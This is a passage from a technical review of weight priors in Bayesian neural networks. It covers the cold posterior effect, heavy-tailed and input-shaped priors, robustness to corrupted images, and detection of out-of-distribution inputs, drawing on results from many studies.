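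Cooling also sharpens the prior, which this argument does not justify. With a Gaussian prior, the sharpening only multiplies the variance by T, so a modeller can undo it by starting with a wider prior.

### Data augmentation

Izmailov and colleagues instead blame data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of each image. Wenzel and colleagues padded each CIFAR-10 image by four pixels on every side, cropped it to its original size at a random position and flipped it at random. This gives 81 positions and two orientations, or 162 versions of each photograph. The versions are too similar to count as 162 separate examples, but together they may carry more information than a single example. The sampler still counted each photograph once, so its posterior may have been too wide.

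To test this, Izmailov and colleagues ran the original sampler with and without augmentation. They also replaced batch normalisation, which makes the prediction for one image depend on the others in its batch, with filter response normalisation, which does not.

| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy, T = 1 | Accuracy, T = 0.1 | NLL, T = 1 | NLL, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.38 | 0.28 |
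| Filter response | Yes | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Batch | No | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Filter response | No | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Cooling helped only when the sampler used augmented images, regardless of the network's normalisation. The labels were equally curated in all four rows, so curation alone did not make T = 0.1 better than T = 1. Curation could still make a milder temperature, such as T = 0.5, better than T = 1, but this comparison did not test one.

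Augmentation does not fully explain the effect either. If the effect arose only because the sampler counts altered images incorrectly, a likelihood that handles them properly should remove it. Cheng and colleagues cite Nabarro and colleagues (2022), who built such likelihoods and found that the effect could persist. The effect also appears in some experiments without augmentation, including the radio galaxy and reinforcement learning studies described below.

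### Was the prior at fault?

Wenzel and colleagues thought the prior was at least partly responsible, since networks drawn from it put nearly all images into the same few classes. They tried changing its variance, but the best temperature stayed well below 1 for every variance. In fully connected networks, the best temperature fell further as the networks became deeper or wider. The team concluded that adjusting the prior's scale offered no simple fix and called for work on other kinds of prior.

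### The weights of trained networks

In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021) looked for a better prior by examining the weights of networks trained with stochastic gradient descent. They used no penalty, so that no assumed prior would influence the weights.

The weights of a fully connected network and a small convolutional network, both trained on MNIST handwritten digits, had heavier tails than a Gaussian, and a Laplace distribution fitted them better. In a 20-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10, the weights had heavy tails in the early layers but were close to Gaussian in the later ones. Fortuin and colleagues suggest that early filters respond to small patches of an image, so they have a few large weights and many near zero.

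The convolutional networks also had correlated weights. Neighbouring weights within each three-by-three filter tended to have similar values. To reproduce this, Fortuin and colleagues designed a Gaussian prior in which the correlation between two weights in the same filter is exp(−d), where d is the distance between them in pixels. Adjacent weights therefore have a correlation of 0.37, and weights at opposite corners have a correlation of 0.06.

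A prior should not depend on the training labels, so basing one on trained weights may seem circular. Fortuin and colleagues compare their procedure to one step of an algorithm that alternates between inferring the weights and refitting the prior. They accept that this risks some overfitting, but they took only the general shape of the distributions from the trained weights and did not fit the prior's parameters.

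A heavy-tailed histogram of trained weights also doesn't show that each weight needs a heavy-tailed prior. Suppose half of a layer's weights come from a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.5 and the other half from one with standard deviation 1.5, both with mean zero. The combined histogram has a kurtosis of 4.9, well above the Gaussian value of 3, although every weight comes from a Gaussian. Separate Gaussian scales for different groups of weights could therefore explain the heavy tails.

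### Heavy-tailed priors in sampled networks

Fortuin and colleagues then tested the priors by stochastic-gradient sampling, with five runs for each setting. They compared the standard Gaussian with a Laplace prior and an even heavier-tailed Student-t prior with three degrees of freedom. For the convolutional and residual networks, they also tested the correlated Gaussian.

In fully connected networks, both heavy-tailed priors gave lower error and NLL than the Gaussian on MNIST and FashionMNIST, except for the Student-t prior on MNIST at low temperatures. The cold posterior effect disappeared under the heavy-tailed priors, and in some cases cooling made predictions worse. These patterns held with different activation functions, with two to four layers, and with the prior variance four times larger or smaller. This is the best evidence that a Gaussian prior can cause the cold posterior effect.

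The heavy-tailed priors did not help in convolutional networks, even though their trained weights also had heavy tails. At T = 1, all the priors performed about equally well. At lower temperatures, the Gaussian priors improved and the heavy-tailed ones got worse. The correlated Gaussian was usually the best, by a small margin on MNIST and FashionMNIST and by a larger one for the residual network on CIFAR-10 at low temperatures. Because the correlated Gaussian helped more at low temperatures than at T = 1, it strengthened the cold posterior effect. A better prior can therefore increase the effect, so its size is not a reliable measure of how bad a prior is.

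The residual network showed almost no cold posterior effect without data augmentation, in agreement with Izmailov and colleagues. Its results are less certain than those for the smaller networks. Fortuin and colleagues checked whether separate runs were sampling the same distribution using R-hat, a statistic that compares the variation between runs with that within them. R-hat should be close to 1, and a common standard is at most 1.01. For the test loss, it was at most 1.007 in the fully connected networks but between 1.05 and 1.13 in the residual network.

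On nine small regression problems, the Student-t prior had the lowest median error on four, the Gaussian on three and the Laplace on two. T = 1 was the best temperature on all nine. R-hat was between 1.5 and 2.5, so the runs had not converged and the ranking is unreliable.

### How temperature changes the comparison

Results at low temperatures are hard to interpret as evidence about the shape of the prior, because cooling affects each family differently. Raising a density to the power 1/T multiplies the standard deviation by √T for a Gaussian and by T for a Laplace distribution. At T = 0.1, a Gaussian therefore keeps 32% of its width and a Laplace distribution only 10%. At the same temperature, a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom becomes one with 39, which is almost Gaussian.

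The likelihood is raised to the same power, so the MAP estimates do not change. As T falls, the samples concentrate around these estimates, and the experiment increasingly compares an l2 penalty with an l1 penalty or another penalty derived from the prior. Heavy-tailed priors may therefore perform poorly in convolutional networks at low T only because their penalties suit such networks badly. At T = 1, where the experiment compares full posteriors, the shape of the prior made little difference in convolutional networks but a considerable difference in fully connected networks.

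### Why the prior scale matters so little

Izmailov and colleagues varied the Gaussian prior's variance and measured the effect on HMC predictions for CIFAR-10 and film reviews. Very narrow priors hurt performance, but a wide range of larger variances worked well. Posterior averaging beat ordinary training at every variance they tried.

This is surprising because the prior largely determines the posterior's width. For most weights, the standard deviation across HMC draws was close to the prior's. A wider prior therefore produces larger weights and usually larger scores, which would make a single network overconfident.

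Izmailov and colleagues suggest that averaging removes this overconfidence. Beyond a certain scale, nearly every network drawn from the posterior is already very confident, so widening the prior further hardly changes its probabilities. But the networks disagree on difficult images. Suppose seven of ten networks give "cat" a probability of 0.99 and the other three give 0.01. The average is about 0.70, and it stays there if a wider prior changes these probabilities to 0.9999 and 0.0001. On some test images, the probability of the correct class did jump between nearly 0 and nearly 1 from one HMC draw to another. Izmailov and colleagues present this as a possible explanation supported by a few examples, and they did not test it separately.

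The explanation does not apply to a single MAP estimate, because it relies on differences between the predictions of several networks. It also requires those predictions to differ in roughly the right proportions, which wide priors do not guarantee.

### Three priors on film reviews

Izmailov and colleagues compared a Gaussian prior, a mixture of two Gaussians and a logistic prior on the film reviews. The logistic distribution has a rounded peak like a Gaussian's but tails that fall off like a Laplace distribution's, and its kurtosis is 4.2. The Gaussian and logistic priors had a variance of 1/40, and the two Gaussians in the mixture had variances of 1/40 and 1/160.

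| Prior | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.866 | 0.029 | 0.311 |
| Logistic | 0.869 | 0.024 | 0.304 |
| Mixture of Gaussians | 0.863 | 0.025 | 0.317 |

The logistic prior was slightly better than the others on all three measures, but each prior had only a single run of 80 draws. Its accuracy advantage over the Gaussian equals about 75 of the 25,000 reviews in the standard test set. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that the choice of architecture matters much more than the details of the prior on the weights.

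Izmailov and colleagues compared prior shapes only in a network that combines convolutional and recurrent layers, which shares weights across positions in the text. Fortuin and colleagues found clear gains from heavier tails only in fully connected networks, so the two results do not necessarily conflict. Neither group found a large effect of heavy tails at T = 1 in networks with shared weights. No one has yet published an HMC comparison of Gaussian and Laplace priors at the scale of the CIFAR-10 run, so the evidence on the Laplace prior comes from less exact methods.

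### Prior families under practical inference methods

Most users don't have the computing power for long sampling runs. Cheng and colleagues tested Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t priors with seven methods that need less computation, and the choice of prior mattered far less than the choice of method and less than the temperature. They used small convolutional networks for MNIST and FashionMNIST and an 18-layer residual network for CIFAR-10, with three runs per setting. The largest difference between priors that they mention was for one type of repulsive ensemble on FashionMNIST, and it was much smaller than the differences between methods.

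Cheng and colleagues trained without data augmentation, yet some methods still showed a cold posterior effect. It was strong for the two mean-field methods and varied for the Laplace approximation. It was weak for repulsive ensembles that push their members' weights apart, and somewhat clearer for those that push their members' predictions apart. The priors, data and network designs were the same throughout, so these differences must come from the inference methods. For mean-field inference, the effect may partly come from the excess predictive variance that Odgers and colleagues found, since a low temperature reduces it.

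Cheng and colleagues contrast their results with the gains that Fortuin and colleagues obtained by sampling. The contrast is weaker than it looks because Cheng and colleagues did not test fully connected networks, the only kind in which heavy-tailed priors had clearly helped. Fortuin and colleagues also found little difference between priors when sampling in convolutional networks at T = 1, and almost no effect of the prior in their mean-field experiments on a residual network.

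The fixed prior scales and the tuning by accuracy also limit the comparison. Cheng and colleagues did not compare each family at its best scale. They chose the learning rate and batch size separately for every combination of prior, method and temperature, which could hide differences between priors, because a different learning rate can partly make up for a poor prior. They attribute spikes in the NLL and ECE of the Laplace approximation to the tuning by accuracy. They recommend choosing the inference method first, then tuning the temperature on validation data, and only then considering the prior family. They say their results do not show that priors are unimportant, since more structured priors might behave differently.

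### A Laplace prior for radio galaxies

In one astronomy study, a Laplace prior appeared to improve both accuracy and calibration. Mohan, Scaife and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Deep Learning Approaches to Radio Galaxy Classification*, trained a convolutional network to sort galaxies into two types by the shape of their radio emission. They had only 584 training images and 104 test images. They used mean-field variational inference and tuned the parameters of four priors on validation data.

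The calibration error in the table compares the network's uncertainty, measured by the entropy of its averaged prediction, with how often it is wrong in each class. The standard deviations follow from the scales that Mohan and colleagues chose.

| Prior | Standard deviation | Test error | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.10 | 14.5% | 30.5% |
| Mixture of two Gaussians | 0.87 | 12.9% | 19.9% |
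| Laplace | 1.41 | 11.6% | 9.7% |
| Mixture of two Laplace distributions | 1.22 | 17.3% | 21.0% |

The Gaussian and Laplace priors differ in test error by about three galaxies, and Mohan and colleagues say the test set is too small to choose a prior on this basis. They put more weight on the calibration results. But the Laplace prior was 14 times as wide as the Gaussian, so either its shape or its width could explain the better calibration. The mixture of two Laplace distributions has heavier tails than a single one, yet it had the highest test error, so heavier tails did not consistently help.

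Mohan and colleagues also had to multiply the divergence between the approximate posterior and the prior by 0.01. Without this change, accuracy stayed around 55%, only slightly better than guessing. The table therefore compares priors at a hundredth of their proper influence. Cooling was still needed with the Laplace prior, though less than with the mixture of Gaussians.

Mohan and colleagues tried two remedies for the cold posterior effect. A training objective designed for models whose assumptions are wrong made no significant difference, and a principled form of data augmentation improved the results but did not remove the effect. They concluded that the cause was curation, because the training set contained only galaxies that the human classifiers had labelled with confidence. They reached this conclusion mainly by ruling out other explanations and did not test it by training on less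 curated labels. Mean-field inference could also have caused the effect.

### Laplace and learned priors in Q-learning

In Q-learning, an agent such as a game-playing program estimates the future reward of each action it could take. A Bayesian version can draw one network from the posterior and follow its estimates for a while. Different draws favour different actions, so the agent explores where its estimates are uncertain. If the posterior is too narrow, the agent may never try a good action, and if it is too wide, it wastes time on bad ones.

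van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025), in *Priors Matter*, found a cold posterior effect here as well. On four simplified Atari games, agents earned more reward at lower temperatures, even in the game on which the researchers had tuned the settings at T = 1. There was no data augmentation and there were no human labels to curate, so neither can be necessary for the effect.

The trained agents' weights again fitted a Laplace distribution better than a Gaussian. Replacing the Gaussian prior with a Laplace prior of the same standard deviation raised the agents' rewards at T = 1 without retuning. Because the standard deviations matched, this is a cleaner test of the prior's shape than the galaxy study. The networks were fully connected, and Fortuin and colleagues had also found gains from heavy-tailed priors in networks of this kind.

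A learned prior did even better. van der Vaart and colleagues fitted a flexible distribution with 11 parameters to the weights in each layer of agents trained on other tasks. In three of the games, this prior nearly closed the gap between T = 1 and T = 0. But it also had a separate scale for each layer, so the further gain may not come from its shape.

They also examined the likelihood, which usually assumes that the differences between successive estimates of future reward follow a Gaussian distribution. Statistical tests rejected this assumption for all 19 tasks they studied. When they replaced the Gaussian with distributions fitted to the actual differences, T = 1 did better than T = 0 in every game except one, where the agent learned nothing. However, all of these agents received much less reward than the agents for which the researchers had changed only the prior. A more realistic likelihood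 can be harder to optimise, so the cold posterior effect can disappear without the predictions improving.

### Accuracy and uncertainty results

The case for heavy-tailed priors is stronger for accuracy than for uncertainty. In Fortuin and colleagues' fully connected networks, these priors lowered error and NLL on both MNIST and FashionMNIST. They made calibration worse on MNIST but better on FashionMNIST, and they made out-of-distribution detection worse on FashionMNIST but hardly changed it on MNIST. In the small convolutional networks, the Gaussian priors did better on almost every measure, but not on calibration on FashionMNIST.

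Since NLL also rewards accuracy, a lower NLL is not enough to show that a prior has made a network's confidence more trustworthy.

Changing the temperature can also improve one measure while worsening another. Wenzel and colleagues found that cooling improved accuracy, ECE and the Brier score on CIFAR-10. Izmailov and colleagues found that on the film reviews it slightly improved ECE but worsened accuracy and NLL. In the fully connected networks with a Gaussian prior, cooling improved calibration on FashionMNIST but worsened it on MNIST, and it worsened out-of-distribution detection on both. A temperature chosen for accuracy can therefore make the uncertainty estimates worse. Other changes to training can do the same. In the galaxy study, randomly rotating the images reduced the Laplace model's test error from 11.6% to 7.4% but increased its calibration error.

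The Q-learning experiments measured reward, which depends on how accurate the estimates are and how well the agent explores. At T = 0, where each network is a MAP estimate, changing the prior had little effect on reward. This suggests that the gain at T = 1 came from a better spread of posterior draws rather than a better penalty, although van der Vaart and colleagues did not measure calibration directly.

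## Priors and inputs unlike the training data

Most of the comparisons above used test data of the same kind as the training data. On altered images, posterior averaging can be much less accurate than a single trained network. Izmailov and colleagues tested HMC on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 16 types of corruption, such as noise and blur, to the CIFAR-10 test images at five strengths each. HMC was the most accurate method on clean images but the least robust to corruption. On most corruptions, the average of 720 posterior draws was less accurate than one network trained by stochastic gradient descent.

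When inputs differ from the training data, users may want a model to be robust and to detect unfamiliar inputs. Robustness means staying accurate on images that are blurred or noisy but still recognisable. Detection means flagging an unfamiliar input, such as an aeroplane shown to a classifier that can only answer "cat" or "dog". The choice of prior affects both, sometimes improving one while worsening the other.

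### Weights that the training data never use

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) traced the loss of robustness to weights that the training data do not constrain. In MNIST, many pixels near the border are black in every training image. If black is encoded as zero, the first-layer weights attached to these pixels are always multiplied by zero, so they never affect the likelihood.

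Let w be one such weight and v all the other weights, with independent priors. The likelihood depends only on v, so the posterior splits into two factors:

p(w, v | D) = [p(D | v) p(v) / p(D)] × p(w).

If the training images give no information about a weight w, its posterior is the same as its prior, however many images there are. The MAP estimate then sets w to zero, the peak of a zero-mean Gaussian or Laplace prior, while each posterior draw takes a random value of w from the prior.

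Suppose the border pixels of a test image now contain noise. The MAP network multiplies these pixel values by zero, so they don't affect its output. In a network drawn from the posterior, the noise reaches the hidden units through random weights. With 100 such pixels, a prior standard deviation of 0.1 for each weight and noise of standard deviation 3, the disturbance to each hidden unit has a standard deviation of about √100 × 0.1 × 3 = 3.

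The network is nonlinear, so averaging over many draws does not cancel the disturbance, even though the weights average to zero. For example, if a ReLU unit's input would be 1 on the clean image, the disturbance makes it output zero in 37% of draws and raises its average output from 1 to 1.76. In linear regression, the disturbance would increase the variance of the predictions but leave their average unchanged.

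Izmailov and colleagues also showed that when one of these pixels takes a very large value c, a ReLU network's scores approach c times a quantity that depends only on the weights. Each draw of the weights therefore chooses its class regardless of the rest of the image. Their proof assumes that the other weights are bounded.

### Any linear dependency has the same effect

Pixels that are always black would be easy to remove. The general result covers any linear relation that all the training inputs satisfy,

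c₁x₁ + … + c_m x_m = c₀,

where the squares of the constants, including c₀, add up to 1. Two inputs that are always equal are an example. For a first-layer unit with weights w_j and bias b, define

u = c₁w₁ + … + c_m w_m − c₀b.

If the first-layer weights and biases have independent Gaussian priors with the same variance s², the posterior for u is the same as its prior, a Gaussian with mean zero and variance s², and the MAP estimate has u = 0. When a test input breaks the relation, the size of the violation does not affect the MAP prediction, but it generally affects the posterior average in a ReLU network.

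The proof reduces this to the case of the black pixels. The bias can be treated as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1, so the relation means that every training input is perpendicular to the vector (c₁, …, c_m, −c₀). If the coordinates are rotated so that this vector becomes the first axis, the first input is zero in every training example, and its weight is u. Independent Gaussians with equal variances keep the same form under rotation, so u is still independent of the other weights and the earlier argument applies.

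A Laplace prior changes under the rotation because it depends on the choice of axes. The data still contain no information about u, so posterior draws still vary along it, but the MAP estimate loses some protection. Suppose a unit needs a combined weight of 1 on two inputs that were always equal in training. The l2 penalty is lowest with a weight of 0.5 on each, so test inputs of 1.2 and 0.8 give the same total as inputs of 1 and 1. The l1 penalty is the same for weights of 0.5 and 0.5 as for 1 and 0, and with 1 and 0 the total rises to 1.2. An l1 penalty therefore reliably protects against inputs that were always zero in training, but not against every dependency between inputs that held in training and fails at test time.

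Izmailov and colleagues tested the theory on the principal components of MNIST, the directions in input space ordered by how much the training images vary along them. In the low-variance directions, posterior draws of the first-layer weights followed the prior almost exactly, and the MAP weights were close to zero. Noise added along the 50 lowest-variance directions hurt the posterior average but hardly affected the MAP estimate. Noise along the 50 highest-variance directions affected both about equally.

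A convolutional network has no weight tied to a particular border pixel, because each filter moves across the whole image. The relevant property is instead a linear relation among the pixels of every small patch. Shifting an image leaves its patches unchanged, while noise breaks the relations within them. This fits the convolutional results, in which posterior averaging performed best on shifted, rotated and rescaled digits, and noise was much more damaging.

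### The size of the loss

Izmailov and colleagues first cite the earlier HMC run on CIFAR-10, in which posterior averaging classified 44% of strongly pixelated images correctly and the MAP estimate 69%, although averaging had been more than five points better on clean images. When a convolutional network trained on MNIST was tested on photographed house numbers, averaging was nearly 20 points less accurate than the MAP estimate. But with a fully connected network, all methods did about equally well on the house numbers. When a CIFAR-10 network was applied to another set of photographs, averaging did better than the MAP estimate but worse than a deep ensemble.

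Very small training sets can cause the same problem, because some combinations of pixels are constant in them by chance. With 50 MNIST images, accuracy was 53.4% for HMC and 66.4% for the MAP estimate. With 1,000 images, the two accuracies were practically equal.

Less exact inference was often more robust. The table gives the accuracy of a fully connected network on MNIST.

| Test images | MAP estimate | Mean-field | HMC |
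|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Changed brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Added stripes | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |
| Rescaled | 77.6% | 70.5% | 69.5% |

The mean-field result follows from a flaw described earlier. When two inputs are always equal in the training data, mean-field inference gives far too little variance to the difference of their weights. This keeps the difference close to zero, which limits the harm to predictions if the two inputs differ at test time. The flaw does not help with a pixel that is always black, because that pixel's weight keeps the full prior variance.

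Deep ensembles are robust because they average MAP estimates, and both the penalty and small initial weights contribute to this robustness. Networks trained without a penalty remained competitive because their unused weights stayed at their small initial values. Larger initial weights made most corruptions more harmful.

The exact size of the gap on CIFAR-10 is uncertain because the separate HMC chains had not fully converged to the same predictions on altered images. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reports that the chains agreed on 90% of the clean test images but on fewer than 60% for some altered datasets, and that one of the three chains was less robust than the others. This weakens the 44% figure more than the explanation, which proofs and the MNIST experiments also support.

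### Why heavier tails do not help

The argument about black pixels holds for any prior that makes the weight independent of the others. Using a Laplace or Student-t prior instead of a Gaussian only changes the distribution of the unused weights. When many of them contribute to the same hidden unit and their variance is finite, their sum is nearly Gaussian anyway, so only the variance matters. A narrower prior would reduce the disturbance, but with one scale for the whole layer it would also restrict the weights the network needs.

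Izmailov and colleagues tried several prior shapes and scales on MNIST, and none matched the MAP estimate on every corruption. Student-t priors matched or beat the MAP estimate on shifts, rotations and similar changes, but still failed on Gaussian noise, brightness and fog. A convolutional network with a Laplace prior did worst. Its accuracy on brightness and fog was close to random guessing, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90%.

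That result does not show that the Laplace shape is worse than the Gaussian, because the researchers tuned each prior's scale separately. On MNIST, the Laplace prior had a standard deviation of 0.58 and the Gaussian 0.1. On CIFAR-10, both had 0.1, and both did worse than the MAP estimate on most corruptions.

The prior's width matters because brightness and fog change the average pixel value. Adding a constant d to every pixel adds d times the sum of a filter's weights to each of its outputs. For a filter with 25 weights drawn from the prior, that sum has a standard deviation of 2.9 under the Laplace prior and 0.5 under the Gaussian. The brightness corruption has d = 1.44 in normalised units, so it typically shifts the filter's output by about 4.2 under the Laplace prior and 0.7 under the Gaussian. A large negative shift makes the ReLU output zero everywhere, and the network loses what that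 filter detected.

A posterior temperature of 0.01 improved the results on noise, as one would expect, because it cuts the standard deviation of the unused Gaussian weights to a tenth. It worsened the results on brightness and stripes and did not significantly improve the average.

### A prior shaped by the inputs

The remedy that Izmailov and colleagues propose is to make the prior narrow only in the directions that the training inputs do not use. They call it EmpCov, for empirical covariance. With inputs shifted to have mean zero, let

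Σ = (1/(N − 1)) Σ_n x_n x_nᵀ

be their covariance matrix. The weights into each first-layer unit then have the prior

w ~ N(0, αΣ + εI),

where α sets the overall scale and ε is a small positive constant. Along a principal component in which the inputs have variance σ_i², the prior variance is ασ_i² + ε. With α = 1 and ε = 0.0001, a component with variance 4 has a prior standard deviation of 2, and a pixel that never changes has one of 0.01. For a convolutional layer, Σ is the covariance of the image patches. The other layers keep an ordinary Gaussian prior. The construction uses the training inputs but not their labels, so it still counts as a weight prior in the sense used here.

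Wang and Aitchison (2022) point out in *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks* that multiplying every input by the square root of Σ and keeping the standard prior has the same effect. The multiplication shrinks the input's components along directions that barely varied in training before the input reaches the network.

EmpCov consistently improved robustness over the standard Gaussian prior for the fully connected network on MNIST and the convolutional network on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, it was the only Bayesian variant tested whose log-likelihood and ECE were consistently competitive with those of a deep ensemble. For the convolutional network on MNIST, it raised accuracy from 32.7% to 58.3% under Gaussian noise and from 90.7% to 96.5% under impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels.

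The first prior did not help much with brightness or fog in that network, and it slightly hurt with stripes. Izmailov and colleagues designed a second prior for these cases, which multiplies the Gaussian by a Laplace density on the sum of each filter's weights. It brought large gains on brightness and fog but none on Gaussian noise. This use of the Laplace distribution is more targeted than placing it on every weight, because a brightness change causes errors through that sum.

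EmpCov can also worsen predictions. In one experiment, ten pixels revealed the class in the training images but not in the test images. Those pixels varied a lot in training, so EmpCov allowed them large weights. The fully connected network's accuracy fell from 90.8% with the standard Gaussian to 87.0% with EmpCov, and its NLL rose from 0.60 to 1.15. Averaging with EmpCov still performed worse than the MAP estimate on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast.

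EmpCov assumes that directions with little variation are unimportant. Wang and Aitchison contrast it with Zellner's older g-prior, which uses the inverse of Σ and so gives such directions larger weights. They suspect that EmpCov suits images and that the g-prior suits informative features measured on very different scales. If a distance is recorded in kilometres instead of metres, its standard deviation falls by a factor of 1,000. Under EmpCov, the prior standard deviation of its weight falls by the same factor if ε is ignored. The feature's typical contribution to a hidden unit therefore falls by a factor of a million, although the information is the same. Under the g-prior, the contribution does not change.

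Wang and Aitchison also note that EmpCov only brought posterior averaging level with deep ensembles. Their own method, ShiftMatch, keeps the prior unchanged and transforms the signals in every layer so that their means and covariances on a batch of test images match those from training. On the most strongly corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it raised accuracy by 24.6 points for the existing HMC samples and by 12.4 for ensembles, and the two then performed very similarly. This supports the account above, because matching the training statistics removed most of HMC's disadvantage without changing any weights. Unlike EmpCov, however, ShiftMatch needs a batch of test images with the same corruption.

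### Confident errors on unknown classes

The corrupted images still had correct answers. In *Prior choice affects ability of Bayesian neural networks to identify unknowns*, Silvestro and Andermann (2020) instead tested whether networks could detect inputs from unknown classes. They left whole classes out of training and counted how often the model assigned members of those classes to a known class with a posterior probability above 0.95. Their networks had two hidden layers of 5 to 20 units, small enough to let them run a sampler for 100 million steps per analysis.

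They compared four priors: a uniform distribution from −5 to 5, a Gaussian with s = 1, a Cauchy distribution cut off at −5 and 5, and a Laplace distribution with b = 1. The data were chemical measurements of Italian wines, gene sequences of influenza viruses, a simulated problem with overlapping classes, and a small subset of MNIST. The table shows the share of unknown inputs that received a confident wrong answer.

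| Dataset | Uniform | Gaussian | Cauchy | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wines | 0.042 | 0.063 | 0.083 | 0.042 |
| Influenza | 0.014 | 0.040 | 0.002 | below 0.001 |
| Simulated | 0.228 | 0.152 | 0.133 | 0.148 |
| MNIST subset | 0.098 | 0.047 | 0.057 | 0.061 |

On influenza, the Laplace prior cut confident errors from 40 in 1,000 to fewer than one in 1,000. The model still identified 99.5% of known viruses correctly and confidently, against 99.7% with the Gaussian prior, so the reduction did not come from a general drop in confidence. The Gaussian prior did better on the MNIST subset, however, and no prior was best throughout. On the wine data, the differences amount to one or two bottles.

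A prior's performance on known classes poorly predicted how well it handled unknown ones. Silvestro and Andermann ranked the priors by the rate of confident correct answers minus the rate of confident wrong ones. On influenza, the Gaussian prior ranked first but made the largest number of confident errors on unknown subtypes. The same was true of the uniform prior on the MNIST subset. Choosing a prior by validation on known classes may therefore select the worst one for detecting unknown classes.

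The choice of prior mattered less than whether predictions were averaged over the posterior. Ordinary networks with Monte Carlo dropout, which averages predictions made with units randomly switched off, gave confident wrong answers to between 30% and 63% of the unknown inputs.

The study cannot separate the effect of a prior's shape from that of its width, since the standard deviations ranged from 1 for the Gaussian to 2.9 for the uniform. Some of the variation may also come from the functions that each prior makes more likely. All four priors gave the classes unequal probabilities before training, so a high posterior probability could partly reflect a high prior probability. Silvestro and Andermann therefore computed Bayes factors, which divide the posterior odds of a class by its prior odds. A posterior probability of 0.93 corresponds to a Bayes factor of 53 if the prior probability was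 0.20, and 252 if it was 0.05. With a strict Bayes factor threshold of 150, the Gaussian prior's rate of confident errors on influenza fell by about half, to 0.019, but was still far above the Laplace prior's.

### Exact inference need not flag unfamiliar inputs

D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, argue that even perfect Bayesian inference does not guarantee that a network will detect inputs unlike its training data. A widespread view is that detection depends on estimating uncertainty about the weights correctly. Valdenegro-Toro takes this view, reasoning that a model cannot predict correctly outside its training set and should therefore be uncertain there.

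Their simplest example has only two possible functions, g and h, which differ at every input. The data come from g and cover a limited range of inputs. After a few observations, Bayes' rule correctly rules out h and leaves no uncertainty at any input, even far outside that range. Uncertainty stays high on unfamiliar inputs only if the prior contains many functions that agree on the training data and disagree elsewhere.

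For a Gaussian process, the variance of the function at a new input x can be written as

k(x, x) − Σ β_i(x) k(x, x_i),

where k is the prior covariance, the x_i are the training inputs and the β_i depend on x and on all the training inputs. The first term is the prior variance and the second is the reduction due to the data. A common choice of covariance is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2l²), which gives every input the same prior variance and lets the influence of each observation fade with distance. With l = 1, one training point and a noise variance of 0.02, the posterior variance is 0.02 at that point, 0.64 at distance 1 and almost 1 at distance 3. Uncertainty is then low only near the data.

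ReLU networks imply a different covariance. Without biases, such a network satisfies f(3x) = 3f(x), so learning its value at x also determines its value at 3x. With a prior variance of 1 at x and the same noise, the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.14 at x and from 3 to 0.42 at 3x, even though 3x is three times larger than any training input. D'Angelo and Henning found similar behaviour in networks with biases. When the training points formed two concentric rings, infinitely wide ReLU networks did not show high uncertainty in the empty centre or in the gap between the rings. HMC on small finite networks gave similar results, so approximate inference did not cause this behaviour.

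The scale of the weight prior also matters. In one regression example, a network fitted the data well whether or not the prior variance was divided by the width, but the two versions had very different uncertainty away from the data. The prior's shape matters less in wide networks.

The argument shows that good detection is not guaranteed, but it may still occur. D'Angelo and Henning also trained Gaussian processes to tell two handwritten digits apart and measured how well the processes' uncertainty separated those digits from pictures of clothing. The AUC was 0.995 with the covariance of a ReLU network with one hidden layer and between 0.893 and 0.990 with the RBF kernel, depending on l. The RBF kernel's advantage in two dimensions disappeared on images, where the distance between pixel values is a poor measure of similarity.

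*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) supports the emphasis on functions. It reports that functions drawn from a ReLU network's prior were nearly straight lines over the range studied, so a function's value at one input constrains its values at distant inputs. A prior whose functions vary throughout the range was the best on average at detecting inputs unlike the training data, among the settings compared. It did less well at ranking the model's errors, so good detection does not ensure that uncertainty is highest where the predictions are worst.

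### When better predictions mean worse detection

Prior knowledge that improves predictions can also remove the uncertainty used to detect inputs unlike the training data. D'Angelo and Henning generated noisy data from a sine wave and compared an RBF kernel with one that allows only periodic functions. The periodic prior had the lower test error, 0.014 against 0.029, and the higher log-evidence, −23.5 against −27.6. But its uncertainty stayed low far outside the range of the data, because periodic functions repeat there. This confidence is justified if the wave does continue, but even then the uncertainty doesn't show that the inputs are new. Choosing the prior by its evidence would therefore select the one that is worse at detecting such inputs.

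*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a classifier's uncertainty is about which known label fits an input, whereas detection is meant to determine whether the input comes from outside the training distribution. A network trained to distinguish cars from trucks may confidently call a dog a truck if the dog shares the features it uses to recognize trucks. It may also be very uncertain about a photograph that shows several known objects, even though the photograph resembles its training data.

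They add that uncertainty about the weights becomes less useful for detecting out-of-distribution inputs as the training set grows. They put a prior on the last layer of a three-class image classifier and used the Laplace approximation. With more training data, the posterior contracted and detection got worse, until it approached that of the MAP estimate. In a result that fits this pattern, Raina and Schmah (2025) found in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* that, with at most 5,000 training images from MNIST or CIFAR-10, Bayesian detection scores beat the corresponding scores from single networks.

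More data removes uncertainty only about the weights that the data inform. If a pixel is black in every training image, the weights on it keep their prior however large the dataset is, so posterior draws continue to disagree about images in which that pixel is lit. This disagreement can help detect unusual inputs, but it also ruins the model's accuracy on noisy digits. It doesn't help a network trained on cars and trucks detect a dog if the dog differs from them only in ways that the network's features do not capture.

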